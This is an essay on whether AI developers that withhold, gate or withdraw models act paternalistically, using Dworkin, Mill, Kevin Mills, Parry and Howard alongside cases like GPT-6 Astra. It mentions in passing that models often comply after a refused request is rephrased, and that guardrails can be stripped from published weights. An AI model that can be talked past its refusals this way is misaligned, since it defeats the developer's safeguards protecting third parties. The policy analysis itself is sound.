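# Paternalism and Evidence in Decisions to Restrict AI Models

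## What paternalism is, and when holding back an AI model counts as it

Paternalism means limiting what people can do, without their consent, for their own good. Philosophers have mostly debated it in law and medicine, using examples such as compulsory seat belts, drug bans and doctors who keep a diagnosis from a patient. The same argument now arises over artificial intelligence, because the companies that build AI models, and sometimes governments, decide who may use a model, in what form, with what safeguards and from when. These release decisions also include withdrawing a model. Developers that hold a model back often say they are doing so for the public's good.

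Marlow and Fenn are two invented AI companies. Each has built a model that is very good at finding security flaws in software, and neither will let the public use it. Marlow's entire announcement reads, "We will not be releasing this model. We have taken this decision for your own good." Fenn reports that its model broke into 31 of 40 common home routers without expert help, explains how it ran the tests, and names an outside laboratory that repeated them and got the same result.

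The public cannot use the model in either case. Whether Fenn's evidence makes a moral difference, or Fenn has just been more courteous about doing the same thing, depends on what would make either restriction paternalistic. The words "for your own good" are less decisive on that question than one might expect.

### Three conditions

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin gives the usual starting point in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*. One party acts paternalistically towards a person, by doing something or by omitting to do it, when:

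- the act or omission interferes with the person's liberty or autonomy;
- the person has not consented to it;
- the party does it only because it believes that this will improve the person's welfare, or in some way promote the person's interests, values or good.

The condition that someone acts without consent is easy to check, and neither Marlow nor Fenn asked the public. Dworkin separates acting without someone's consent from acting against their will, so the condition holds even when a person knows nothing of the matter and has neither agreed nor refused. A developer that quietly keeps a model in-house therefore meets it even if nobody outside complains. But a shop that orders a chatbot limited to discussing the shop's own products has consented to that limit, so the limit is not paternalistic toward the shop.

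Whether declining to sell something interferes with anyone's liberty is a much harder question, and Dworkin calls interference the trickiest condition to capture. Force, lies and imposed requirements clearly count. But a father might doubt that one of his children can manage money and leave that child's share to a sibling, with instructions to spend it in the child's interest. The child had no legal claim on the money, and Dworkin does not think the father has interfered with the child's liberty. Dworkin is less sure about a wife who hides her own sleeping pills so that her potentially suicidal husband cannot take them.

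An unreleased model seems much like the inheritance, since Marlow built it and nobody outside Marlow has a claim on it. A shopkeeper who decides not to stock fireworks takes away no one's freedom. If the same is true of a developer that merely declines to sell a model, the developer cannot be acting paternalistically, whatever its motives.

Several philosophers resist that conclusion, and Begon's *Recent Work on: Paternalism* collects their cases. In Seana Shiffrin's, a person refuses to help someone build shelves because she thinks learning carpentry would do him good and does not trust him to learn without a push. The refusal takes nothing from him, but Shiffrin still counts it as paternalism because the would-be helper has put her own judgement in place of his on a matter that was his to decide. Jonathan Quong thinks it would be paternalistic for him to refuse to lend someone £50 for fear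 that they would spend it on heroin, even though the money is his. His definition of paternalism does not mention liberty. Under it, A acts paternalistically towards B if A tries to improve B's welfare in some decision that B faces, and does so out of a low opinion of B's ability to handle that decision well, assuming that B has the relevant information.

On Quong's definition, keeping a model from ever reaching the shop can be paternalism. Under the definition's clause about information, however, someone who steps in because B blamelessly lacks a fact is not judging B's abilities. Nobody outside Fenn could have known about the routers before Fenn ran its tests, so Fenn insults no one by holding the model back until the results are out. It does insult people if it goes on refusing them the model for their own sake after they have read the results and still want it.

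The comparison with the shopkeeper also obscures the difference between a seller who refuses to sell and a state that forbids the sale. In *On Liberty*, Mill (1859) objected to bans on selling alcohol, opium or poisons as infringements on the buyer's liberty, since they aim to make a commodity hard or impossible to get. A state that imposes such a ban comes between a willing seller and a willing buyer, and so does a government that orders a developer not to release a model. When a developer itself decides not to release a model, customers can try another developer, if there is one.

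It seems best to count both the government's order and a single developer's refusal as limits on what people can do, and to treat the order as the more serious one. The refusal becomes more serious as substitutes become scarcer. Withdrawing a model is more serious than never launching it, because people have come to rely on it by then.

### The harm principle and the unsafe bridge

Mill's harm principle is that society may use power over competent adults against their will only to prevent harm to others. Dworkin, in an earlier essay also called *Paternalism* (1972), points out that the principle contains two claims, that preventing harm to others is sometimes a good enough reason for compulsion and that a person's own good never is.

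Mill warns that damage to other people does not always justify interference. For example, whoever wins a place in an overcrowded profession does so at the losers' expense, and society rightly allows this. A developer that can show a danger to third parties has therefore answered the charge of paternalism, but it still has to show that the danger justifies a restriction.

Mill illustrates the claim about a person's own good with a man about to cross a bridge. If an official knows the bridge is unsafe and has no time to warn him, the official may seize him and turn him back. Mill sees no real infringement of liberty in this, because liberty consists in doing what one desires and the man does not desire to fall into the river. But if the bridge is only risky, nobody except the man can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the risk. The official ought then to warn him and let him cross,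 unless the person crossing is a child, delirious, or too excited or absorbed to think properly.

Most of the harm a chatbot might do to its own user, such as giving bad medical advice or encouraging a reckless investment, resembles the risky bridge because there is usually time to warn the user. Mill thinks the law may require warning labels on poisons, since any buyer would want to know what is in the bottle. He objects to requiring a doctor's certificate for every purchase, which would prevent some honest buyers from getting the poison and make it more expensive for the rest. To guard against buyers who mean to poison someone else, he proposes a register in which the seller records the buyer's name and address, the quantity and the stated purpose. The register leaves honest buyers free to buy. Vetted access to an AI model is more restrictive, because the developer or a government decides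 in advance whether each user may have it.

Joel Feinberg built a general doctrine on cases like the bridge. He defines soft paternalism as interfering with a choice only when it is uninformed or not fully voluntary. Begon lists coercion, ignorance of the facts, a disturbed emotional state and lack of thought among the ways a choice can fall short. If the man knows about the bridge and still wants to cross, a soft paternalist lets him go, even if he means to die. A hard paternalist overrides informed, voluntary choices too. A company practices soft paternalism if it delays a companion chatbot for a month while it publishes what it has learned about users becoming dependent, and then sells to any adult who has read the warning. Refusing to sell to those adults as well, for their own sake, would be hard paternalism.

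Soft paternalism can justify more restriction than it seems to. Voluntariness comes in degrees, so someone has to decide how voluntary a choice must be. Begon notes that soft paternalism can support a general ban on a harmful activity on the ground that people often take it up non-voluntarily. A developer could make that argument about almost any model, since few users understand how one works.

If a developer restricts a model on the ground that people do not know the danger, but withholds the test results, it is preserving the ignorance it uses to justify the restriction. It could remove that ignorance by publishing the results, which would restrict nobody. Dworkin does not count even compulsory disclosure, such as truth-in-advertising law, as paternalism, because it only gives consumers information that rational people would want before they choose.

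### From open weights to withdrawal

How far a restriction limits people depends on what remains open to them. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, break access down into the parts of a model that a developer shares, what people may do with those parts, and which groups get them. Developers can combine these in many ways. The main options are these:

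| Release decision | What the public can do |
|---|---|
| Open weights: the developer publishes the learned numbers that make up the model | Run the model privately, study it, retrain it, try to strip out its safeguards, pass on copies |
| Public service with safeguards | Put questions to the model through a website or programming interface, while a safeguard classifier (a program that screens requests or answers) blocks those it judges dangerous |
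| Vetted access | Nothing directly, unless the developer or a government approves them |
| Staged release | Use a weaker version, or wait, while the developer widens access step by step |
| Internal use only | Nothing, while the developer's own staff go on using the model |
| Withdrawal | Nothing from that day on; people who built on the model must find another |

A developer can withdraw a model only if it has kept the weights on its own machines. Once the weights are open, as Kembery and colleagues stress, copies can travel anywhere and last indefinitely, so one poor decision in one place creates a risk everywhere. This is a serious argument for restricting access at first and loosening it later, but not a decisive one. Too little access also causes harm, including useful applications that nobody builds, safety research that comes too late, and control of the technology by fewer people.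 Kembery and colleagues cite experts who think this harm could also be difficult to reverse.

People can also be allowed to use a model but lack the means to do much with it. Solaiman (2025), in *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release*, distinguishes between a model's being available and its being accessible. Anyone may download the weights of Llama 3 405B, a very large model from Meta, but many people can't afford the computing needed to do much with it. ChatGPT requires no technical background. That ease of use can also help people who intend harm, and Solaiman gives the example of an attacker who blew up a Cybertruck in January 2025 after working on his plan with ChatGPT. Still, most people may be able to do far more with a cheap public service than with published weights, and a developer that withholds the weights while running such a service has restricted most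 people only slightly.

A company that limits a model to internal use or vetted access is exempt from its own restriction, whereas lawmakers must obey the seat-belt laws they pass. Marlow's engineers can keep using the model that Marlow thinks is too dangerous for everyone else. Cornell argues in *A Third Theory of Paternalism* (2015) that paternalism expresses the idea that the actor knows better than the person acted upon. If so, it is especially irritating for people to hear from Marlow that the restriction is for their own good.

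### Whom the restriction protects

Suppose a developer switches off its model's stock-picking advice because customers keep losing their savings on it. The developer is restricting the same people it wants to protect, which Dworkin calls pure paternalism. His example is seat-belt laws. Now suppose the developer is willing to sell the feature, but a government forbids it for the customers' sake. This is impure paternalism, because the government restricts the seller to protect the buyers, as it would by banning the manufacture of cigarettes.

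Dworkin thinks it is mistaken in theory and hypocritical in practice to defend the cigarette ban as preventing the manufacturer from harming others. Smokers can avoid the harm if they choose, since it requires their cooperation, whereas people who breathe a factory's fumes have no such choice. He adds that impure paternalism may need stronger reasons than the pure kind, because the manufacturer loses some liberty and the loss is not even for the manufacturer's own good.

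The factory is the right comparison for a model that writes programs for breaking into hospital computers, because the patients at risk have never used the model. A developer that withholds it is protecting third parties, so Mill's principle does not rule out the restriction. The same is true of Fenn's routers, as long as the worry is that strangers will break into them rather than that owners will damage their own.

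A model that helped amateurs grow a contagious germ would endanger its users as well as other people. A user may accept the risk of infection for himself, but he cannot accept it for his neighbours, so the harm to them is enough to justify restricting the model.

A restriction can be non-paternalistic even when there is no wrongdoer. Suppose each job applicant gains by having a model send out a thousand applications a day, but all applicants are worse off once everybody does so. A cap would restrict the same people it benefits, and they may well want it. Dworkin borrows Mill's argument that workers may all want a shorter week but be unable to get it unless the law binds everyone. Such a law is not paternalistic, because it carries out the workers' own judgement of their interests. However, the argument holds only if the people being restricted recognise the benefit, and a restrictor who has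 not asked them is guessing that they do.

A company may also restrict a model to protect itself. It may announce that the model is too dangerous to release when the real reason is that the model costs too much to run or that the company's lawyers fear a lawsuit. Companies are often entitled to restrict a model for these reasons, but doing so is neither paternalism nor the prevention of harm to others, and the announcement is false.

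Real decisions seldom fit these categories neatly. Dworkin had trouble finding purely paternalistic examples even among laws. Legislators may have made motorcyclists wear helmets purely for the riders' sake, yet the Rhode Island Supreme Court upheld such a law partly because riders who take such risks could end up dependent on public support. Dworkin thought this reasoning very dubious. Grill (2018), in *Paternalism by and towards Groups*, adds that people who act together may do so for different reasons, which is true of any company. At Fenn, the security engineers may be worried about router owners, the lawyers about liability and the finance office about the price of computing, while one director may be worried, for the customers' own sake, that some of them would end up in prison.

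Taken literally, the "only" in Dworkin's third condition would mean that Fenn, like nearly every other large organisation, is not acting paternalistically. Dworkin himself asks whether the condition is too strong. A better method is to ask whether each reason would support the restriction without the others. If the safety of router owners is enough, the restriction doesn't depend on the director's paternalism, and customers have little reason to complain of paternalism. But if a free tool already breaks into the same routers, the marginal risk, meaning the danger that a release adds to what people can already do with other available tools, is small. The restriction then needs some other reason to justify it, and that reason may be the director's.

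### Existence, reason, evidence and the means of checking

Outsiders can weigh the reasons in this way only if they know enough about them. People who call for "transparency" do not distinguish among four things that a restrictor might disclose.

The most basic thing users need to know is that a restriction exists. A service could send certain questions to a weaker model without telling anyone, and users would assume the poor answers were the best the technology could do. They could hardly consent to the restriction or object to it if they didn't know about it.

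Next comes the reason, which should include what the harm is and how it would come about. Marlow's "for your own good" leaves out both, so it barely qualifies. "This model could help strangers break into your router" is a reason, and a reader can tell from it that the restriction is mainly about harm to others. But it may be untrue. The evidence for it would include the result of 31 routers out of 40, the conditions of the test, and how often people manage the same thing without the model.

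People have to take evidence on trust if nobody can examine it, however precise the figures are. The means of checking are therefore a separate item. The developer could provide the test materials, or give model access to an independent evaluator, which is an outside body that reruns the tests or reviews the developer's data. Fenn's outside laboratory provides some of this checking, but how much depends on who chose the laboratory and what it was free to publish.

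Whoever restricts a model can stop at any of these points, and at different points for different audiences. In *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions* (2024), Kembery and Reed described access decisions at leading AI companies as often "ad hoc, opaque" and short of empirical support. They suggest that a decision to open a model to some group come with a long report on the tests, the risks and benefits, and the conditions under which the decision would change, and a shorter document for the public. The same contents would suit a decision to keep a model closed. The conditions for changing the decision may be the most useful part, because outsiders can hold a developer to conditions it named in advance.

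Publishing test results doesn't change a company's motive for restricting a model. If Fenn had held its model back purely to keep customers from harming themselves, the restriction would have been paternalistic even with a hundred pages of results, and it would have become hard paternalism once the customers had read them. But the results might persuade some of those customers to agree to the restriction, and they let everyone else see whose safety is at stake. Marlow may have been concerned about the same routers. If so, its restriction was never paternalistic, though one phrase in its statement made it sound that way. Readers who have only Marlow's two sentences can't tell whether it was protecting those routers, thought its customers were fools, or couldn't afford the electricity.

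## The view that adults should decide for themselves

Suppose Marlow did think its customers were fools, and was right about many of them. It expects them to use the model on their own home networks, break something and lose their family photographs, but no strangers are in danger. People who think adults should decide for themselves would say that Marlow should tell its customers all this and then sell them the model, and that the government should leave both the company and its customers alone.

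Marlow knows more about the model than its customers do, but it can publish what it knows. It cannot learn what a particular customer has at stake, such as whether he keeps copies of the photographs, or whether he would enjoy the tinkering more than he would miss them. Mill's official likewise could not know what was at stake for the man at the risky bridge. On this view, even a customer who is plainly about to make a mistake has a claim to be left alone, because both the network and the mistake are his own.

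Few philosophers hold the view without exceptions. Begon finds that even the firmest opponents of paternalism call it presumptively wrong, which means a strong enough reason could justify it. She also finds that Mill and Feinberg were both reluctant to let people sell themselves into slavery. So the dispute is mostly about how strong the presumption is and what could override it.

Some of the case for presuming that adults should decide for themselves concerns whoever sets the restrictions more than the user. Software that refuses one kind of request can refuse any other kind just as easily. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) examines political refusals in language models and distinguishes what a model can recognise from what its guardrail does. A model may be able to tell criticism of a government from help with organising people against it, and refuse both anyway. The paper argues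 that political restrictions built into a general-purpose model keep some features of state information control and change others, though it does not claim that guardrails are censorship in digital form. A model can also refuse a user's first request and then comply after a little rephrasing, as the paper notes, so a restriction like that mainly affects people who accept the first refusal.

### Mills's two reasons

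The philosopher Kevin Mills (2024), in *Technology, liberty, and guardrails*, offers developers a rule that would limit this power. He defines guardrails as restrictions on what a technology can do that prevent people from misusing it, by some standard of misuse. He isn't against them as such, and he thinks developers sometimes have a duty to install them. His argument runs roughly like this:

1. Guardrails cost users something even when they work, because they stop people from pursuing projects that we think they are free to pursue.
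2. If developers had unrestricted authority to install guardrails, they could impose that cost for any reason they liked, and this is incompatible with proper respect for users' freedom.
3. A guardrail therefore needs one of two justifications. It must prevent people from misusing the technology by accident, or it must be a proportionate means of preventing them from using it to violate other people's rights.

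The first step is clearest in the Tang Institute's *Moral Guardrails in ChatGPT*, an account of a talk Mills gave at Phillips Academy, an American school. Its examples are refusals that users often met at the time. ChatGPT would not help anyone make an explosive device, and it would not write a story in which the covid vaccine caused major health problems. DALL‑E, an image generator, would not draw violent, hateful or adult pictures.

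Mills's rule seems to treat these cases differently. It easily allows blocking help with explosives, because that protects other people's rights. The vaccine story is fiction, and writing it violates nobody's rights. A reader might later pass it off as news, but being wrong in public, or even lying about medicine in general terms, doesn't obviously violate any particular person's rights either. The rule also gives no clear grounds for blocking an adult picture of an invented person, though it does allow blocking one of a real woman who never agreed to it.

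Anyone who adopts the rule has to accept that users will write propaganda for causes the developer detests, make ugly jokes, and lose money on schemes the model helped them plan. Some will also violate other people's rights, because a proportionate guardrail lets some attempts through. Mills accepts this, saying that we may have to get more comfortable with developers releasing technologies that people will inevitably misuse to some extent. He counts other people's objectionable uses among the drawbacks of liberty. In the talk he also asked whether installing a guardrail can ever be praiseworthy, rather than merely permissible or required. His rule leaves little room for praise, because blocking bomb-making is probably no more than a developer's duty, while a developer that blocks the vaccine story wrongs its users a little.

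An obvious objection is that developers have freedom too. A ghostwriter may turn down a commission because she finds it repellent, and it would be odd if a company of a thousand people could not do the same. The best reply is probably that a client can find another ghostwriter, but a user may find no substitute for the few largest developers. If so, the duty to let adults decide depends on competition, and it restricts the largest developers heavily but a small one hardly at all.

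The permission to prevent accidents is also broader than it appears. A user who wipes a hard disk by mistake has clearly had an accident. The case is less clear for someone who chats to a companion bot every evening and finds after a year that he has stopped seeing his friends, because he intended every conversation but not the result. If that counts as accidental misuse, a developer can use Mills's first heading to restrict many things that Mills presumably wanted to protect. A developer that follows the spirit of the rule would warn this user or offer him a limit that he can switch off.

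A mathematical result limits how proportionate some restrictions can be. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) considers a language model that can produce any finite string of text, and a computer program, called a guard, that screens the output. The paper proves that the guard can block every forbidden output and pass every permissible one if and only if some algorithm can decide whether any given output violates the policy. No such algorithm exists for some precise policies, such as a ban on any program that would ever erase a file when run. A guard that blocks everything forbidden under such a policy must also block infinitely many permissible outputs.

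"Infinitely many" may be less alarming than it sounds, because most of those outputs could be things nobody would ever ask for. The proof gives no error rate, and the paper states that it does not show guardrails to be ineffective. But the proof does mean that a developer can't always satisfy Mills by building a better filter. The developer has to decide how many innocent requests to refuse in order to stop one harmful one, and two people who both accept Mills's rule could give answers that differ by a factor of a thousand.

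The argument is weakest where it relies on the idea of violating rights. A hobbyist might know that his experiment could start an outbreak, think it unlikely, and go ahead. His case falls between an accident and an attack, because he knows the danger but isn't trying to hurt anyone. If exposing strangers to a risk violates their rights, Mills's rule allows developers to stop him, but it may also allow nearly every other restriction, since most useful tools put somebody at some risk. If only actual harm violates rights, the rule doesn't let developers stop him until people are ill. A sensible position lies between these and sets a threshold for how much risk is too much. Which restrictions are justified then depends mostly on where that threshold is, and a principle about liberty doesn't tell anyone where to put it.

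The rule also does not obviously allow restrictions that users want for themselves. The cap on automated job applications, for example, does not prevent accidents or protect anyone's rights. Mills could reply that applicants who agree to the cap have lost no freedom.

### What the wrong is, and whether evidence repairs it

Under Mills's rule, Marlow should sell, but the rule doesn't explain what Marlow would be doing wrong if it published a thorough report on its customers' likely mistakes and still refused to sell. Philosophers disagree about what makes paternalism wrong. Marlow would satisfy all three accounts below if it published the evidence and let each adult choose, but the accounts lead to different conclusions if it publishes the evidence and keeps the restriction.

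Seana Shiffrin objects, as in the case of the shelves, to one person taking over another's decision. As Begon reports her view, the paternalist need not be thinking of the other person's welfare at all. In one of Shiffrin's cases, a park ranger stops a difficult climb because the climber's spouse would be grief-stricken if it went wrong. In another, someone at a conference interrupts a questioner to put the question more eloquently. A developer that blocks advice on solo mountaineering would still be open to Shiffrin's objection even if it did so for the sake of the climbers' families.

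On this account, publishing the evidence doesn't lessen the wrong if the restriction stays. Marlow is still making a decision that belongs to its customers, and if anything the insult is greater because they are now better able to make it themselves. The timing of the evidence matters a great deal. Begon cites Daniel Groll's example of a doctor who fears that an unconscious patient will refuse surgery and so operates before the patient wakes. The doctor acts paternalistically even if the patient would have agreed, and producing the scans afterwards doesn't change that. Shiffrin thinks that reasoned persuasion respects a person's agency, so a developer that presents its evidence first, and is prepared to lose the argument, commits no wrong.

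George Tsai thinks even persuasion can be paternalistic, because giving people reasons can pre-empt their own thinking. A developer that makes its chatbot answer every motorcycle question with accident statistics discloses plenty of evidence but still shows little confidence in its users' ability to look into the matter themselves.

Begon says that few people share Shiffrin's intuitions about the ranger and the conference, and that Shiffrin gives no account of which matters properly belong to a person. That omission is serious for AI, because people disagree about which matters those are. *On the Normative Connection between Paternalism and Rights* keeps the idea of taking over a matter within someone's legitimate sphere, but requires that the actor both distrust the person's agency and be concerned for the person's own good. Under this definition, the ranger would not be acting paternalistically,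 though the climber might still object that the ranger had no right to interfere.

Jonathan Quong argues that paternalism is wrong because it treats an adult as if he lacked, at least for the moment, the ability to form, revise and rationally pursue his own idea of a good life. The paternalist trusts her own reasoning, willpower and control of her emotions, but not his. Evidence can affect this objection, depending on what the evidence is about. Results like Fenn's, about a danger that customers could not have known of, imply nothing about their abilities. But if Marlow revealed a trial in which 40 per cent of customers read a clear warning and wrecked their networks anyway, that would be evidence about the customers themselves. If Marlow refused to sell because of that evidence, its report of the trial would document the low opinion of customers that Quong objects to.

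The trial results might still justify the restriction. Quong claims only that paternalism is presumptively wrong, so large enough benefits can outweigh the wrong, and disclosure would let outsiders check whether the benefits are that large. Disclosure would do little for the careful 60 per cent, because an average doesn't show which group a given customer belongs to. Quong separately objects to general policies because they ignore such differences.

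Some philosophers doubt that a low opinion of people's judgment is insulting when it is accurate. Begon notes the argument that everybody reasons badly some of the time, so acting on this fact need not demean anyone. It seems strange to say that a well-supported belief about people's mistakes lowers their moral standing, since hardly anyone thinks that standing depends on skill with computers. If these critics are right, evidence matters more than Quong allows. A developer with good data would be responding to an ordinary human weakness, rather than assuming that the public is stupid, as a developer with no data would be. The public could tell which kind of developer it was dealing with if developers disclosed their data.

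The newest of the three accounts, Jonathan Parry's *Why paternalism is wrong (when it is wrong)* (2026), treats the matter as a question of ownership, or something close to it. People have a right to control how others may use their bodies and property, and Parry argues that competent people have a similar right over how others may use their good. In a talk with the same title, Parry (2024) concluded from this that once we reject a benefit, nobody may justify an action by pointing to that benefit.

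If an adult's refusal rules out his own benefit as a reason for restricting him, further evidence of that benefit makes no difference. Someone who takes a neighbour's car without asking, in order to have it serviced, can't justify taking it by showing a receipt for the work. Similarly, Marlow could prove that the restriction would save a customer's photographs, but the customer has already ruled out that reason. His refusal would not rule out harm to other people, however. Fenn could still cite the strangers whose routers were at risk, because the customer has no right to waive their safety.

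LSE's summary of Parry's paper (2026) describes the wrong a little differently, as seeking to benefit people without adequately consulting their will. On that wording, disclosure matters more, at least before people have decided, because a developer can hardly consult them adequately about a danger while hiding what it knows. The developer would also have to ask people what they want and take account of their answers. This is more practical than it sounds for a product with millions of users, because the developer could let each adult switch a protective limit on or off. It could then justify the limit by its benefits to those who chose to keep it.

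*Paternalism and Exclusion* opposes the strategy of morally ruling out a person's well-being as a reason for acting, and names earlier work by Parry among its targets. The strategy is hard to accept in extreme cases. A user might read proof that an investment is a fraud, insist on sending his savings anyway, and have told the developer never to interfere. If his welfare no longer counts at all, the developer has no reason even to make him wait ten seconds. Most people would probably say that his welfare still counts for something but that his refusal usually outweighs it. On that weaker view, the size of the benefit from interfering matters, and so does the evidence for it.

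### Howard's case for broad access

A customer who had happily agreed to Marlow's restriction would have no complaint under any of these accounts. Jeremy Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, would still object, because he is mainly worried about who ends up with the power. Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, published the essay in July 2023, four months after GPT‑4's release. He was responding to the European Parliament's version of the EU's AI Act and to a white paper that proposed safety standards, and possibly licences, for the most capable models.

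Howard regards a model as a general-purpose device, like a computer or a pen. Nobody can guarantee that a computer will never be used to send a blackmail threat. A regulator who insists on that guarantee for AI must therefore limit the public to a narrow service, while the company's own staff keep access to the full model. Howard thinks ordinary liability law can deal with people who misuse AI if it turns out to be a modest technology. If it turns out to be enormously powerful, those with full access will be far stronger than everybody else, and he argues that such large differences in power have historically ended in violence and subservience.

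He also expects some people to get around the restriction. Ambitious people can train their own model, which he estimated in 2023 would cost around $100 million. They can obtain someone else's through bribery, blackmail or theft, since a model is only a very long list of numbers. Or they can get a job at the company that owns it or the government office that issues the licences. The restriction reliably keeps out only people who can't afford to train a model and wouldn't dare to steal one.

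Howard argues that publishing a powerful model would help defenders far more than attackers, because most people aren't trying to hurt anyone. Specialists in computer security and biological weapons could study it without a company's permission and share what they found. He draws on computer security, where experts regard hiding how a system works as a poor way to protect it.

Howard feared that regulation might effectively ban open models, but developers have continued to publish very large ones, including Meta's Llama 3 405B. His worry that only a privileged few would have the full model still applies, now that developers and governments choose who may use certain systems. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* supports his premise that nobody can promise perfect safety in general, but it weakens the argument he builds on that premise because it finds that developers can enforce some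 particular policies exactly. An imperfect guardrail can still prevent a lot of harm, and a law can require one without demanding a guarantee of safety.

Howard's description of the technology is now the most outdated part of his argument. He argued that developing a model cannot be harmful, because models only calculate numbers and do nothing until someone uses them. That was a fair account of a chatbot in 2023. Developers have since connected models to tools and set them long tasks with little supervision, including during testing. Such a model could damage an outsider's computer before its public release, and laws about how customers use the product would apply too late to prevent it.

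Howard also wrote that "we have time", and cited an estimate that the chance of transformative general AI by 2043 was below 1 per cent. It is too early to know whether that forecast is right. But Howard says elsewhere in the essay that no data allow definitive predictions about how far AI can go, which is a reason not to rely on the estimate or to be sure that there is time. His other argument for patience is that regulation may be impossible to undo once it has made some companies rich, as happened for decades with leaded petrol. This argument deserves weight, and it applies at least as strongly to publishing a model, because nobody can recall the copies.

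### When one user can endanger many

The hardest case for this view is a tool that is harmless in nearly everyone's hands and catastrophic in a few. Suppose a model could guide an amateur through making a contagious germ, and one user in a million would deliberately start an outbreak with it. If each user has an independent chance *p* of doing so, the chance that at least one of *n* users does is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That is about 63 per cent with a million users and above 99.99 per cent with ten million. These figures are invented, but with enough users, an outbreak becomes almost certain even if each user is almost certainly no threat.

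Respect for each person's choices doesn't count against a restriction here, because the person who dies in the outbreak didn't choose the risk. Mills can accept the restriction without giving up his view, since deliberately infecting people clearly violates their rights. He can still demand that the restriction be proportionate. If the developer can block only the model's help with germs, it has no excuse for withholding the whole model.

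Howard's position is much harder to defend. A determined user can strip the guardrails out of any published model, so his remedy removes the protection that Mills permits. He answers that society should regulate harmful uses, punish the people responsible, and harden whatever they might attack. He would require people to disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure, with safety checks before the riskiest connections. If someone could make a dangerous pathogen on a benchtop DNA printer, he would secure the printers. He concedes that this would be a big job, but thinks it would be smaller and less intrusive than policing the world's computers.

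Punishment may not deter someone who wants to start an epidemic, because he may not expect to survive or be caught. It also can't undo the deaths he causes. The argument in this case therefore has to rest almost entirely on hardening, and Howard is right that hardening has an important advantage. A secured printer stops an attacker whichever model he used, including a stolen one, whereas a guardrail on one company's model stops only that company's customers.

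But hardening takes time, and attackers don't have to wait for it. Howard reasons that if AI can find a weak point for attackers, it can also find it for defenders. Finding a weakness is often quicker than fixing it, though. With Fenn's model, every router maker in the world could learn about the flaws in an afternoon, but the makers would still have to write the repairs and get them onto machines that their owners have not thought about in years. An attacker needs only one forgotten router. Mills could support holding the model back while the makers work, because the restriction would protect third parties and would end once the repairs were in place. Howard would have to weigh that restriction against the months in which only Fenn's staff had the model. For a germ the wait could be much longer, because somebody would have to secure the printers, wherever they are, and find a way to protect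 the people that an attacker might infect.

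## The view that a dangerous model may be held back

Fenn can withhold its model from the public while router makers write patches, without thinking badly of anyone who wanted to use it. Defenders of restriction usually begin with a case like this, where the danger is to people other than the user. They also argue that a developer need not sell a system that doesn't reliably follow instructions, and may sometimes protect users from themselves. Only the last argument is paternalistic. Each argument needs its own evidence, so it matters which one a developer is making.

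### Danger to strangers

Under Mill's harm principle, a developer may hold a model back to protect strangers without treating its customers like children. OpenAI relied on this argument when it limited GPT‑6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. A month earlier, it had told Axios that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in the model (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, Axios, 2026). A model at that level can potentially find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance (*"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, Axios, 2026). When OpenAI refuses to help with a break-in, it is not acting for the customer's own good, just as a locksmith isn't when he refuses to open a door for a man who can't show that he lives there.

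OpenAI held back only part of Astra. It gave the model first to a limited set of organisations, promised it to paying customers within days, and kept the strongest cyber features for a small group of trusted testers. For everyone else, it combined the model's trained refusals with safeguard classifiers and later detection of abuse. It also trained Astra to refuse more requests from users it had flagged as potentially high-risk.

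But almost everyone such safeguards restrict would never attack anybody, and some honest users lose a good deal of help. In November 2026 OpenAI released two successors, GPT‑6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT‑6.2 Sol. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports OpenAI's results from a test on recently published flaws in the Chrome browser and its V8 engine. GPT‑6.2 Astra ran code of its choosing on the target in 53.5 per cent of attempts, against 31.5 per cent for GPT‑6 Astra. OpenAI responded by tightening the default limits. It concedes that they block some legitimate research into security flaws, and that the new models are less useful than GPT‑6 Astra even for permitted security work.

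A rough calculation shows how such a restriction could still be worthwhile. Suppose a fraction *p* of users would attack strangers, each doing *h* of damage beyond what they could do with other tools, and the restriction stops a share *s* of that damage. If it costs the average honest user *c*, it prevents more harm than it causes when *s* × *p* × *h* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *c*. With one attacker in 100,000 users, $10 million of extra damage per attacker and a restriction that stops half of it, the left side is $50 per user. Most users never ask about security flaws and lose nothing, so the average cost could be well below $50 even if a few researchers lose weeks of work. These figures are imaginary, but the calculation shows why marginal risk matters. When *h* is close to zero, the restriction causes more harm than it prevents, even if the model looks alarming in a test.

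The researcher may object that he has harmed nobody and shouldn't be restricted because of other people's crimes. People accept similar burdens elsewhere, such as bag searches at airports, because nobody can identify the attacker in advance and everyone on the plane benefits from the search. That comparison holds when the burden is small and the researcher has some way to show that he is honest. It doesn't excuse a developer that permanently refuses him access and gives him no way to apply.

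His better objection is that his work protects the same strangers. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* acknowledges that a model that helps defenders find flaws could also help an attacker exploit them. If a hospital's security staff can't use the model, they may miss flaws it would have found, and the patients are less safe. The developer therefore has to count the attacks those defenders would have prevented before it can claim to be protecting anyone.

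Supporters of restriction answer that a developer can first give the model to people who maintain important software, so they can find and repair flaws. The developer can then release it to everyone else once the repairs are out, or once attackers could get something similar anyway. If a repair takes three months and attackers need six to obtain a comparable model, the repair arrives in time. If attackers need only one month, the head start still helps with whatever maintainers fix in that month, whereas releasing the model to everyone on the same day would give them no head start.

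Anthropic, another large developer, took this approach with Claude Mythos Preview, which it gave to about 50 organisations. *Mythos Sets the World on Edge*, an essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's site, calls it sensible to let the vendors of the most widely used software patch first. But it questions whether fifty companies have the expertise to protect medical devices, industrial controls and regional banking software. A model may do worse on such software because its training data included less of it, but an attacker who knows the field could make up for that. The essay recommends giving access to academics and specialists as well. This would probably help, though each extra organisation increases the risk that someone steals or misuses the model.

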